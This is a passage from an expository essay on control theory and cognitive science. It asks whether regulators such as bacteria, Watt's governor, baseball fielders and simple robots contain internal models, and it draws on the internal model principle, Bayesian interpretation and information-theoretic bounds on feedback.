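Cognitive scientists often use "model" differently, to mean a set of beliefs about the world that an agent updates as evidence comes in. When the hidden state changes over time, this updating is called Bayesian filtering. Baltieri and colleagues prove that if neither system has inputs, every model in their own sense can be interpreted as a Bayesian filter that works with sets of possible states instead of probabilities.

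They obtain the beliefs by reversing μ, assigning to each state of the model the set of all states of the modelled system that correspond to it. When a 12-hour dial shows 3, the assigned belief is that the time is 3:00 or 15:00. An hour later the dial shows 4, and the belief has correctly changed to 4:00 or 16:00.

A normal filter would use an observation to narrow this down, which the dial can't do because it has no input. It is still a consistent reasoner, but only because the interpretation gives it a coarse model of the clock. In that model, a clock at 3:00 may go to either 4:00 or 16:00, since the dial doesn't distinguish between them. Even an exact observation of 3:00 would leave both times possible an hour later, so ignoring it doesn't change the dial's belief about the time then.

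The same applies to a controller that has become autonomous. Its beliefs keep up with the environment, but no observation changes them. They also never overlap, because each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the controller. Ordinary beliefs can overlap, as when someone first thinks the temperature is between 15 °C and 20 °C and later thinks it is between 18 °C and 23 °C. Baltieri and colleagues therefore consider Bayesian interpretation the more general notion of a model, and the 2025 theorem for embodied agents uses it in place of the control theorists' notion.

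### What a nonlinear plant does to the internal model

Control engineers have also extended the principle to nonlinear differential equations, where the practical question is how to build the controller. Byrnes and Isidori developed a theory for loops that never settle at a fixed point. They define the steady state as the set of states that trajectories keep approaching, derive conditions that any solution must meet, and use nonlinear internal models to design controllers.

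The difficulty is that a nonlinear plant can create signals that the exosystem doesn't produce. Take the plant from the linear examples, x' = −x + u + d, and suppose that the exosystem produces sin t but that the signal is distorted on its way in:

d = sin t + 0.4 sin³t = 1.3 sin t − 0.1 sin 3t.

The distortion has added a wave of frequency 3. The earlier controller, with its oscillator of frequency 1, still removes the sin t part completely but leaves an error of amplitude 0.01 at frequency 3. A second oscillator, of frequency 3, would remove this error too. A differently shaped distortion would add other frequencies and require other oscillators.

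In the linear case, the designer could copy the exosystem and leave out the plant. Here the controller needs an oscillator of frequency 3 because of how the plant distorts the signal. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) describes the exosystem and the plant as mixing in the signals that the controller must reproduce. A change in the plant can therefore change which internal model is needed, which threatens the robustness that made the linear theorem useful.

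Integral action still brings the error to exactly zero after small nonlinear changes to the plant, provided that the disturbances and targets are small and constant and the original loop is stable enough. The reason is the same as for the heater and doesn't depend on the plant's equations.

For periodic signals, the designer can build in an oscillator for each of a chosen set of frequencies. If the loop stays stable and settles into a motion with the same period as the signals, the error contains nothing at those frequencies, even if the plant is nonlinear. This is because an oscillator driven at its own frequency builds up without limit, which can't happen in a loop that has settled. The error can still contain other frequencies, as it did in the example. With one regulated output, an integrator and oscillators for three frequencies need seven state variables.

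Bin and colleagues consider a disturbance that is a sine wave of known frequency, distorted in a way the designer knows only approximately. They prove that if the true distortion may differ from the assumed one by any small continuous change, no smooth controller with finitely many state variables can guarantee exact regulation, meaning that the error goes to zero. Roughly, the distortion can vary in infinitely many independent ways, but the controller has only finitely many variables to match it.

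This is why the necessity of an internal model is not a general result for nonlinear systems. The linear theorem covers every controller that regulates exactly and robustly. No smooth, finite controller does that for a problem like the distorted sine wave, so the corresponding statement is vacuously true. Wonham's abstract theorem still applies to nonlinear systems that meet its conditions, but it assumes perfect regulation. Bin and colleagues regard fully extending the linear result as an open problem, and they argue that engineers who want robustness should aim for a small error rather than zero error.

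Engineers still use internal models to keep that error small. *A nonparametric learning framework for nonlinear robust output regulation* (2023) distinguishes linear, nonlinear and "generic" internal models. A generic one can achieve practical semiglobal regulation, which means the designer can make the final error as small as desired from any bounded range of starting states chosen in advance. As in the linear case, though, a high enough proportional gain can also keep the error small without an internal model.

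## Test cases: the bacterium, the steam-engine governor and the fielder

A bacterium, a steam-engine governor and a fielder running to catch a ball all regulate something, and none of them obviously compares possible actions before choosing one. Researchers understand all three well enough to test the theorems on them. The bacterium contains a tiny internal model in the control theorists' sense. Watt's governor has none, and the engine's speed changes with the load, as the internal model principle predicts. Researchers still disagree about what internal model, if any, the fielder has.

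### How a bacterium gets back to its usual tumbling rate

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new random direction. The textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the cell compares concentrations of a chemical over time. It is too small to compare them at two places at once. While the concentration of an attractant is increasing, the cell tumbles less often, so it tends to keep swimming toward higher concentrations.

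This works only if the tumbling rate returns to its usual value after a lasting change in the background. Otherwise a high concentration would suppress tumbling permanently, and the cell couldn't respond to any further increase. Biologists call this return exact adaptation, and *E. coli* does this across background concentrations that vary by a factor of more than 100,000. In control terms, the disturbance is the concentration of attractant. The outcome is the activity of the cell's receptors, which sets the tumbling rate.

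Attractant makes the receptors less active almost immediately, and a slower process then restores their activity. One enzyme, CheR, makes the receptors more active by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups to them, and another, CheB, removes the tags. In early models of this process, the activity returned to exactly the right level only if the enzyme concentrations were exactly right.

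Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that two assumptions make such tuning unnecessary. CheR works at its top speed all the time, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version of their model, a receptor is either tagged or untagged, and only tagged receptors can be active. If M is the amount of tagged receptor and A is the total activity, then

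dM/dt = V₁ − V₂ × A / (K + A),

where V₁ and V₂ are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is a constant that describes how readily CheB binds. M stops changing when

A = K × V₁ / (V₂ − V₁).

The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this formula, so the final activity is the same at every concentration.

With the invented values V₁ = 1, V₂ = 3 and K = 10, A settles at 5. If half of the tagged receptors are active, M is 10. Attractant then reduces the active share to a tenth, so A drops to 1 and the cell tumbles less. CheB has fewer active receptors to work on and removes only 0.27 tags per unit of time, while CheR still adds 1. M therefore grows until it reaches 50 and A is back at 5.

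M plays the same role as the stored total in the heater's integral controller. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model. They also argued that any robust mechanism of perfect adaptation needs some form of integral control.

The second assumption is essential. If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the rate of removal would depend on the attractant directly as well as through A. Activity would then return to its old value only for particular pairs of concentrations.

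### Changing the enzymes

Barkai and Leibler used a computer to test a more detailed version of the model, in which each receptor had several tags. They randomly doubled or halved each of the model's biochemical parameters. More than 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, although the time they took to adapt varied widely.

Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, tested the prediction in living bacteria in 1999. They engineered cells so that they could adjust CheR production, added enough of the attractant aspartate to suppress nearly all tumbling, and measured how far the tumbling rate recovered. As CheR rose from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the time needed to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the usual tumbling rate roughly tripled. At every CheR level, the cells returned to the tumbling rate they had before the aspartate, within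 experimental error.

Changes to other proteins gave similar results. In the table, precision is the tumbling rate without attractant divided by the rate after the bacteria adapt to it, so 1 means exact adaptation.

| Change | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 |
| CheB at 0.4 times the normal level | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 |
| CheB at 12 times the normal level | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 |
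| No CheZ, a protein that switches off the tumbling signal | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Two receptors and four other signalling proteins at about 5 times the normal level | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 |

Cells with a mutant CheB that active receptors could not chemically activate still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. Many biologists had thought that the feedback loop created by this activation produced exact adaptation. Barkai and Leibler's mechanism doesn't need that loop, because in their model the feedback comes from CheB acting preferentially on active receptors.

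Later measurements of signalling inside the cell showed less exact adaptation. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* (2017) reports that activity in single cells recovered to 79% of its earlier level on average, with a wide spread between cells. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2014) reports that recovery was less complete at larger doses of every attractant tested, possibly because a receptor has only a few places for tags, which limits the running total. Because the cell's error doesn't quite reach zero, the internal model principle strictly applies only to the idealised model. The evidence for the integrator comes mainly from the biochemistry and the experiments, and the theorem provides secondary support.

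### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's theorem is awkward to apply to a cell. It requires a division into plant and controller, which a cell doesn't have ready-made. It also requires regulation to continue despite arbitrary small changes to the plant. Sontag pointed out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) that, under this second requirement, *E. coli* would have to adapt perfectly even if there were arbitrary direct connections between the outside chemical and the motor signal, which seems hard to check in an experiment.

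Sontag replaced both requirements with signal detection, which means that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output, its rate of change or some higher derivative. Some such condition is necessary because a system whose output is always zero adapts to everything without needing a model. A bacterium has to detect a new signal before adapting to it, whereas engineers usually want the output to show no change at all. A driver, for example, would prefer a car's suspension to hide a bump completely.

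Suppose a system detects signals in this way and its output goes to zero for every input in some class. Sontag proved that, under further technical conditions, a change of coordinates splits the system into two parts. One part receives only the output, and when the output is zero it can generate every input in the class. If the class consists of constants, this part is typically an integrator.

A change of coordinates can reveal an integrator where none is visible. Take the circuit

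m′ = u − m

y′ = −y + u − m,

where u is the input, m is a delayed copy of it and y is the output. For any constant input, m settles at u and y settles at 0. The output doesn't feed back into m, so this looks like pure feedforward. But let z = m − y. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z′ = y, so z is a running total of the output. Rewriting the second equation in terms of z gives y′ = −2y − z + u, which is integral feedback.

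The integrator in this circuit is a difference between two quantities rather than a single component, and finding it takes algebra on the whole system. The arrangement is also fragile. If m copies only 90% of the input, so that m′ = 0.9u − m, the output settles at 0.1u and exact adaptation is lost. Sontag's theorem therefore implies internal models even in finely tuned systems, while Yi and colleagues' argument for integral control concerns robust ones. A biologist who observes perfect adaptation can't conclude from Sontag's theorem that a particular molecule acts as the integrator.

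In *E. coli* the total is easier to find. Sontag adds the two variables in a published model, the receptors that have bound attractant and those that haven't. The rate of change of the sum equals the gap between the actual activity and its steady level. Sontag remarks that applying the theorem is then pointless, since the internal model is already visible.

### A model of "no change"

The bacterium's internal model has the equation θ′ = 0, which describes a quantity that never changes. According to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), this model is necessary, and often sufficient, for regulating against any constant environment. Xiao and Doyle state that a system adapts perfectly if and only if it contains an integral control variable. The cell therefore models only that the background concentration stays constant, whatever its level.

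That assumption is false whenever the cell is making progress. In the linear example, a controller with one integrator left a constant error when the disturbance was a ramp. The bacterium's navigation depends on this error, although an engineer would regard it as a defect. As a cell swims up a gradient, the attractant concentration keeps rising, so its receptor activity stays below the usual level and it continues to tumble less often. A second integrator would remove the error, and the cell would gradually lose its bias towards the attractant during a long climb.

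*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* similarly describes how integral feedback turns the cell's sensory system into a differentiator, which responds to the rate of change of its input, combined with a filter that smooths out fast noise. This makes the system highly sensitive. In Barkai and Leibler's model, a change of about 1% per second in the share of receptors that hold attractant is enough to make the cell drift at about a thousandth of a millimetre per second.

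Besides this copy of a constant disturbance, the cell has a model in two weaker senses. Once the cell has adapted, its methylation level is a function of the background concentration and therefore also shares information with it. But the cell has no world model. Its methylation level is the same whether the nearest food is to the left or to the right, and encodes no prediction of what the cell would meet if it swam for another second. Cells still find food because their runs last longer when they are heading toward it.

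Engineers have also built integral controllers into cells on purpose. Mustafa Khammash's group at ETH Zurich proposed a circuit with two controller molecules, Z₁ and Z₂, that bind to each other and so put each other out of action. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ and makes Z₂ at the rate θX, where X is the amount of the protein under control and θ is a constant. Z₁ promotes the production of that protein. Because each binding uses up one molecule of both kinds, it leaves their difference unchanged, so

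d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θX.

The difference can settle only when X = μ/θ. If μ = 10 and θ = 2, the cell ends up with 5 units of the protein, even if something else in the cell starts to consume it, as long as the loop stays stable.

The group later proved that this is essentially the only controller structure that gives integral feedback for arbitrary networks inside a cell with noisy dynamics. They also built a working version in living cells and used it to control growth. The integrator is again a difference between two quantities. It is imperfect in practice because a growing cell dilutes its contents, which shrinks the stored difference. If dilution removes 1% of the difference per unit of time and the protein's production requires a difference of 50, X settles at 4.75 instead of 5.

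These controllers contain no description of the network they regulate. The designer needs to know that Z₁ raises X and that the loop will be stable, much as the designer of a heater controller needs to know that the heater warms the room.

### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor kept steam engines at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

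The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this device famous outside engineering in a 1995 article, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* Van Gelder first imagined a governor that works like a computer program. It measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates the necessary change in steam pressure, works out the valve setting and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor solves the same problem with no such steps. Van Gelder described its arms by the equation

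a″ = (nω)² cos a sin a − (g/l) sin a − r a′,

where a is the angle of the arms, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction at the hinge. The arms influence the engine at every moment, and the engine influences the arms. Van Gelder argued that "representation" is too crude a word for this relationship, partly because the angle corresponds to the speed only once both have settled. The mind might work in the same way, as a dynamical system that doesn't manipulate representations.

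William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. The speed can't operate a valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle changes with the speed and can operate the valve. The valve responds to the angle because of what the angle indicates about the speed.

Bechtel seems to be right if "represent" has this modest sense. The arms lag behind changes in speed, but the mercury in a thermometer also lags behind changes in temperature, and people still read the temperature from it. His conclusion matters little for the theorems, though, because on his account the angle represents the engine's present speed, which is the outcome the governor regulates. Any controller that uses error feedback has something that indicates the present outcome.

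The internal model principle raises a different question, which is whether the governor can hold the right speed when the load changes. Setting a″ and a′ to zero in van Gelder's equation gives the resting angle of the raised arms:

cos a = g / (l n² ω²).

If a governor's arms are 0.3 metres long and its spindle turns at the same rate as the engine, the arms rest at 34 degrees at the intended speed of 60 revolutions per minute. The factory then connects more machines, and the engine needs a valve opening that the linkage provides only at 18 degrees. The arms rest at that angle when the speed is 56 revolutions per minute, so the engine runs four revolutions per minute too slowly for as long as the extra load lasts.

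This is the same error the room had under proportional control. The speed alone determines where the governor's arms rest, so the governor cannot hold the valve further open while the speed is exactly right.

James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868), one of the first mathematical papers on control, distinguishes "moderators" from true governors. A moderator's correction depends on how far the speed is above normal, so the final speed still varies with the load. Watt's governor is a moderator by this definition. A true governor has a part that keeps increasing the resistance as long as the speed is too high and reverses when it is too low. This is integral action, and it brings the engine back to the same speed under any load within its range.

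The arms of Watt's governor rest at a different angle for each load, so anyone who knows the linkage can work out the load from the angle. If the engine had a true governor, with integral action, the arms would return to 34 degrees under every steady load, and one would have to work out the load from the position of the integrating part instead.

Watt's governor therefore has a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, at least approximately, since the valve's position follows the engine's speed. It also shares information with the engine. But it has no copy of even a constant load, and it doesn't forecast anything. Van Gelder and Bechtel could both accept this description, since they disagree mostly about which of these relationships should be called a representation.

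### Where the fielder runs

A baseball fielder has to reach the place where a high ball will come down. The traditional explanation is that fielders predict where it will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* attributes a detailed version to Saxberg, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle and uses them to simulate its flight internally. The fielder then runs to the predicted place and waits.

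In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a rule that needs no prediction. Let γ be the ball's angle of elevation as the fielder sees it. The fielder should run so that tan γ rises at a constant rate, accelerating backwards if the rise speeds up and forwards if it slows down. Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation.

The rule works because of the shape of the ball's path. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that lands after T seconds has a height of (g/2) × t × (T − t) at time t. Tan γ is this height divided by the ball's horizontal distance from the fielder. If the fielder keeps tan γ equal to kt for some constant k, that distance must be

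g × (T − t) / (2k),

which shrinks to zero exactly when the ball lands. The fielder doesn't need to know g, T or the landing point.

For example, take a ball that stays in the air for four seconds and lands 80 metres from the batter. The table gives tan γ for three fielders who stand still.

| Distance from the batter | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | What the fielder should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
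| 70 m | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 | Run back |
| 80 m | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 | Stay |
| 90 m | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 | Run in |

Chapman's rule covers balls that come straight at the fielder. For balls to one side, one proposal is that the fielder also keeps the ball at a constant bearing. Under a rival rule, the linear optical trajectory, the fielder runs so that the ball's image moves along a straight line.

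In most catches, these accounts all predict similar running paths, so Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) used virtual reality to test them against each other. Experienced players ran to catch simulated balls, some of which changed their vertical motion in mid-flight in ways that no real ball could. A player relying on an early prediction should run to the wrong place, while one cancelling optical acceleration should respond to the new motion. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with both other theories. This is good evidence that fielders use visual feedback throughout the catch. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they predict the landing point but keep revising the prediction.

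Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose a fielder of that second kind. Their model estimates the flight time from what the fielder sees at the start:

T = 2Dγ′ / (gα),

where D is the ball's diameter, γ′ is the rate at which its elevation angle grows and α is the angle it fills in the field of view. A similar formula gives the landing point, and the fielder keeps updating both estimates while running. Unlike Chapman's rule, these formulas contain the strength of gravity and the size of the ball.

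Aguado and López-Moliner therefore changed both in virtual reality, by 10% in either direction. If gravity is 10% too strong and the fielder assumes its normal value, a flight of 3.5 seconds should seem to last 3.85. Chapman's rule has no such bias, because it leads the fielder to the right place under any constant gravity. After excluding one participant, they analysed data from 11 people who had each attempted 900 catches. The running paths and the timing of the responses agreed well with the predictive model.

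However, the task may have encouraged prediction. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come back to eye level. They couldn't use feedback from the ball to time the press because they couldn't see it. The landing points were also only three metres from where participants started, much closer than in many real catches.

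*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports the view of Chodosh and colleagues that fielders do not need to watch the ball continuously. In their view, real fielders such as Willie Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) asked whether Chapman's rule could account for how people judge that a ball is catchable, given how fast they can run and accelerate. They concluded that these judgments have some other basis.

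A more fundamental objection is that a simple rule may result from planning with a model. Belousov and colleagues (2016), in *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies*, treated catching as an optimal control problem under uncertainty. Their simulated catcher has a model of the ball and of its own movement, sees the ball imperfectly and chooses actions that make a catch likely with little effort. When it had time to watch the ball continuously, it behaved as the four main rules in the literature describe. With different amounts of noise, or a reaction time that was long compared with the flight, it switched to predictive behaviour.

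This shows that a fielder who appears to follow Chapman's rule may have a full model, but not that the fielder needs one. Belousov and colleagues used a model to find the policy, but a fielder could learn the same policy through years of practice and store only the rule. The repaired good regulator theorems left the same gap between behaviour and mechanism. The switch to prediction is more informative, because a rule that only cancels the present optical acceleration can't reproduce it.

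If fielders only follow Chapman's rule, they have very little of a model. Their running responds to the scene and so shares information with the ball's flight, but nothing in the rule represents the landing point. The rule depends on gravity being constant but doesn't contain gravity's value. If Aguado and López-Moliner are right, fielders also have a model that predicts the ball's future path. This is still not quite a world model, because the ball's path doesn't depend on what the fielder does. To plan, a fielder would also have to predict the results of running in different ways.

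### Robots that use the world as its own model

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots at MIT without a central map or planner. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that explicit models get in the way and that it is better "to use the world as its own model". His robots ran layers of simple behaviours at the same time. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and higher layers could override parts of the lower ones. One robot, Herbert, moved around offices and collected empty drink cans.

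These robots are convincing counterexamples to the slogan that every good regulator contains a world model, but they don't contradict the theorems. A robot that avoids walls needs to keep its distance within a range, not at an exact value, so the internal model principle doesn't apply. Conant and Ashby's criterion is so weak that the robots could satisfy it just by responding consistently to their surroundings.

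The approach was less suited to a robot that had to return to places on request. Maja Matarić, working in the same laboratory, built a robot called Toto that recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors and stored how they were connected. Given one of these landmarks as a goal, Toto could find a route to it. It had no central planner, but it had a map, spread over many small behaviours. Toto needed the map because its goals varied, whereas a robot that only wanders and avoids obstacles can do without one.

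Valentino Braitenberg had described even simpler machines in the book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each side. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. If the left sensor receives 3 units of light and the right sensor 2, the right motor runs faster and the vehicle turns left towards the light. A vehicle with uncrossed wires turns away. Braitenberg observed that people readily describe the first vehicle as aggressive and the second as cowardly.

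The wheel speeds are a function of the light at the sensors, so the vehicle has a model in Conant and Ashby's permissive sense. It has no memory, so it contains no copy of anything that generates disturbances. The vehicle can't predict where it would go if the wires were different or if it turned the other way. Virgo and colleagues list Braitenberg's vehicles among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. They resolve the conflict by letting an observer attribute beliefs to such a machine, though these may be trivial, like those attributed to a doorstop.

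### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, based a theory of behaviour on feedback. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that organisms vary their actions until what they perceive matches an internal reference value, rather than calculating which actions will have the desired effect. Higher-level control systems act by setting the reference values of lower ones. A driver who wants to stay in the middle of a lane, for instance, changes the desired position of the steering wheel, and lower systems adjust the muscles.

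A simple tracking task illustrates the idea. A person uses a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer secretly pushes the cursor around. The cursor's position is the sum of two quantities:

cursor = handle + disturbance.

If the person keeps the cursor near zero, the handle's position must stay close to minus the disturbance, which the person never sees. An observer who recorded only the handle and the disturbance might conclude that the person had an excellent model of the disturbance. In Conant and Ashby's sense, the observer would be right, because the action is very nearly a function of the disturbance. But the match comes from the feedback loop and would disappear if the screen went dark.

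Powers's view fits the bacterium and Chapman's fielder well, but the internal model principle still applies to organisms. Holding the cursor exactly on the mark against a constant push requires an integrator somewhere in the person or the arm, and simulations of this kind of task usually include or approximate one. This is consistent with Powers's claim that control doesn't require prediction, because an integrator contains no forecast of what other actions would do.

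Feedback alone has more trouble when a correction would come too late, as with Ashby's mouse and cat. Powers also didn't try to explain all thought as feedback from the world. His 1973 book describes an imagination mode, in which a control system's output returns to it as a remembered perception instead of producing an action. A person could use this to try out an action without performing it. But the trial would be informative only if the remembered perception resembled what the action would have produced, and generating such perceptions for untried actions requires a world model.

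## Models attributed by an observer, and models measured as shared information

The internal model principle requires exact regulation, so it doesn't apply to most of the machines that seem to manage without a model, such as Brooks's robots and Braitenberg's vehicles. Several later theorems cover such machines. They don't require linearity, exact regulation or a particular kind of controller, but they use "model" in a weaker sense. In one theorem, a model is a description an observer can give of the regulator. In the others, it is the amount of information the regulator shares with its surroundings.

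### An agent and its environment as coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues start with two machines, an agent and an environment, that interact in steps. The agent's internal state x determines its action r(x). The environment, in state y, responds to the action by moving to a new state y′ and producing a sensor reading s. The agent's old state and the reading then determine its new state, u(x, s). Both machines are deterministic, and together they form one system whose state is the pair (x, y).

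An observer picks a good set G, which contains the pairs that count as success. For a thermostat, G might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. For an animal that regulates its body temperature, G restricts the agent's state instead of the environment's.

The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set R of pairs lies inside G and is forward-closed. Forward-closed means that if the system's state is in R now, it will also be in R at the next step. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever. Virgo and colleagues call R a regulating set.

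This definition is broad, because R can be very small. A pencil balanced exactly on its tip stays upright if nothing disturbs it, so a motionless hand next to it is a good regulator of the pencil from that one starting position.

Consider a thermostat with two states, on and off, in a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 23 °C or above and "medium" in between. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a hot reading turns it off, and a medium reading leaves it as it was. From (on, 20), the system goes through the cycle

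(on, 20), (on, 21), (on, 22), (off, 23), (off, 22), (off, 21)

and back to the start. These six pairs form a regulating set.

### Why every good regulator has consistent beliefs

R determines the belief map B, which sends each agent state x to the set of environment states y such that (x, y) is in R. In the example, B(on) is {20, 21, 22} and B(off) is {21, 22, 23}. When the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the temperature is 20, 21 or 22 °C.

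Such an interpretation is consistent only if the beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Suppose a reasoner knows that the environment is in one of the states in B(x), takes the action r(x) and then reads s. The reasoner can work out the possible new states by applying the environment's rule to every state in B(x) and discarding the results that would have produced a different reading. B(u(x, s)) must contain all the remaining states, and it may contain others because the reasoner may forget.

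To prove this, let y′ be any state that the reasoner still considers possible. Then y′ came from some y in B(x), under the action r(x), with the reading s. By the definition of B, the pair (x, y) is in R. Since R is forward-closed, the next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is also in R. So y′ is in B(u(x, s)), as required. The argument also works in reverse, so R is forward-closed if and only if the beliefs update consistently.

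Because R lies inside G, the agent's goal is met in every state that it "believes" possible. This gives the theorem that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as holding consistent beliefs according to which it is always succeeding. An earlier theorem by Baltieri and colleagues applied only when the controller could observe the plant fully, but this one doesn't have that restriction.

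The thermostat illustrates the forgetting, since its two states can hold at most two beliefs. When it is on, the heater moves the possible temperatures from 20–22 °C to 21–23 °C. A medium reading narrows these to 21 or 22 °C, but the thermostat stays on, and B(on) still includes 20 °C. From a hot reading, a reasoner could infer that the temperature is exactly 23 °C, but the thermostat only switches off, and B(off) is 21–23 °C.

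### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop's one fixed belief is R. If the environment's state is in R now, it will still be in R at the next step, so a reasoner who is willing to forget the details can keep the same belief even when the environment is complicated, with draughts and people passing through.

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who gathers evidence until only one suspect is left. If there are six suspects and a clue rules out three, the detective's state changes and so does the set of people who could be guilty. An observer's interpretation would then reflect what the detective has actually learned. They attribute the difference to how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment, but leave open how to measure this.

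The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Its two beliefs share two of their three temperatures, and they overlap even more if the observer chooses a larger regulating set:

| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| The six-pair cycle | 20–22 °C | 21–23 °C |
| The largest set inside G | 19–24 °C | 20–25 °C |

Both interpretations of the same thermostat satisfy the theorem. This is one reason Virgo and colleagues hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which someone predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

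The system's dynamics still limit which beliefs an observer can attribute to it. For example, an observer can't interpret the thermostat as believing, whenever it is on, that the temperature is exactly 20 °C. One step later the temperature would be 21 °C, the reading would be medium, and the thermostat would still be on.

The observer also supplies the knowledge of how the environment works. To check the updates, the observer has to know that the heater warms the room by one degree per step, but nothing in the thermostat needs to record this. The check also uses the environment's rule only for actions that the agent takes. In the six-pair cycle, the heater is never off for a step that starts at 20 °C, so a model in which the room would drop to −40 °C in that case still passes the test. The attributed model can therefore be badly wrong about untried actions, which a planner would need to compare.

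Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues don't conclude that designers should start by building a model. Their theorem covers every good regulator because it allows trivial models. So far it applies only to deterministic systems, and they say that how to extend it to random ones isn't obvious.

### How much a measurement can improve control

Information theory lets us study regulators without asking how they are built or how to interpret their states. In 1969, Conant argued that regulation is closely tied to the "transinformation" between a regulator and what might be called its opponent. Conant and Ashby credited this work with suggesting that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation.

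The usual name for transinformation is now mutual information. For two uncertain quantities X and C, it is

I(X; C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X, C),

where H(X, C) is the entropy of the pair. It measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, on average.

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used it to limit what feedback can achieve. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts and X′ its state afterwards. An open-loop controller chooses its action C without information about X, while a closed-loop controller measures X first. Their bound is

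H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that open-loop control can achieve.

Their example is a system with one bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its entropy is 1 bit. Flipping it without looking doesn't reduce this, so ΔH_open is 0. A controller with a perfect sensor gathers 1 bit of information, flips every 1 and leaves every 0, and the final entropy is 0. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it provides only 0.53 bits. The system then ends up at 1 instead of 0 in 10% of cases, so the final entropy is 0.47 bits, and the reduction again equals the information gathered.

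A controller can also waste information. If the bit starts at 1 in 20% of cases, the same sensor provides 0.36 bits of information, but following its readings reduces the bit's entropy by only 0.25 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd summarised the result by calling feedback a zero-sum game, in which each bit of information lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control does. This is true only if ΔH_open has the right definition. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in state 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the controller has two actions. The first sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. The second sends 3 and 4 to state 1, state 1 to 2, and state 2 to 3. Without information, either action reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. With one bit of information, telling it which half the system is in, the controller can always send the system to state 1. This reduces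 the entropy to 0, which is 1.5 bits lower than without the information.

A measurement changes the distribution that the action is applied to, so Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the most uncertainty an open-loop controller can remove from any starting distribution. If the system is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, the first action alone removes one bit, so ΔH_open is 1 bit and the bound is 2 bits, which the controller reaches. The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each reading. The measurement removes I(X; C) of uncertainty on average, and none of the open-loop controllers can remove more than ΔH_open from what is left.

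The bound also gives different information requirements for the two small games used earlier to illustrate Conant and Ashby's theorem. In the addition game, ΔH_open is 0, so the regulator needs the full 1.585 bits of information. In the multiplication game, ΔH_open is already 1.585 bits, so the stuck switch needs none.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their bound to chaotic systems. If every available action doubles the range in which the state might lie, the controller needs at least one bit per step to keep that range from growing.

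All of this information is about the present state. The one-bit controller needs the bit's value when it acts, and it can discard the reading immediately afterwards. The bound therefore sets a minimum on how much a controller must sense, but doesn't require it to store anything about how the system works. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit that the bound also applies to one action at a time.

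### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

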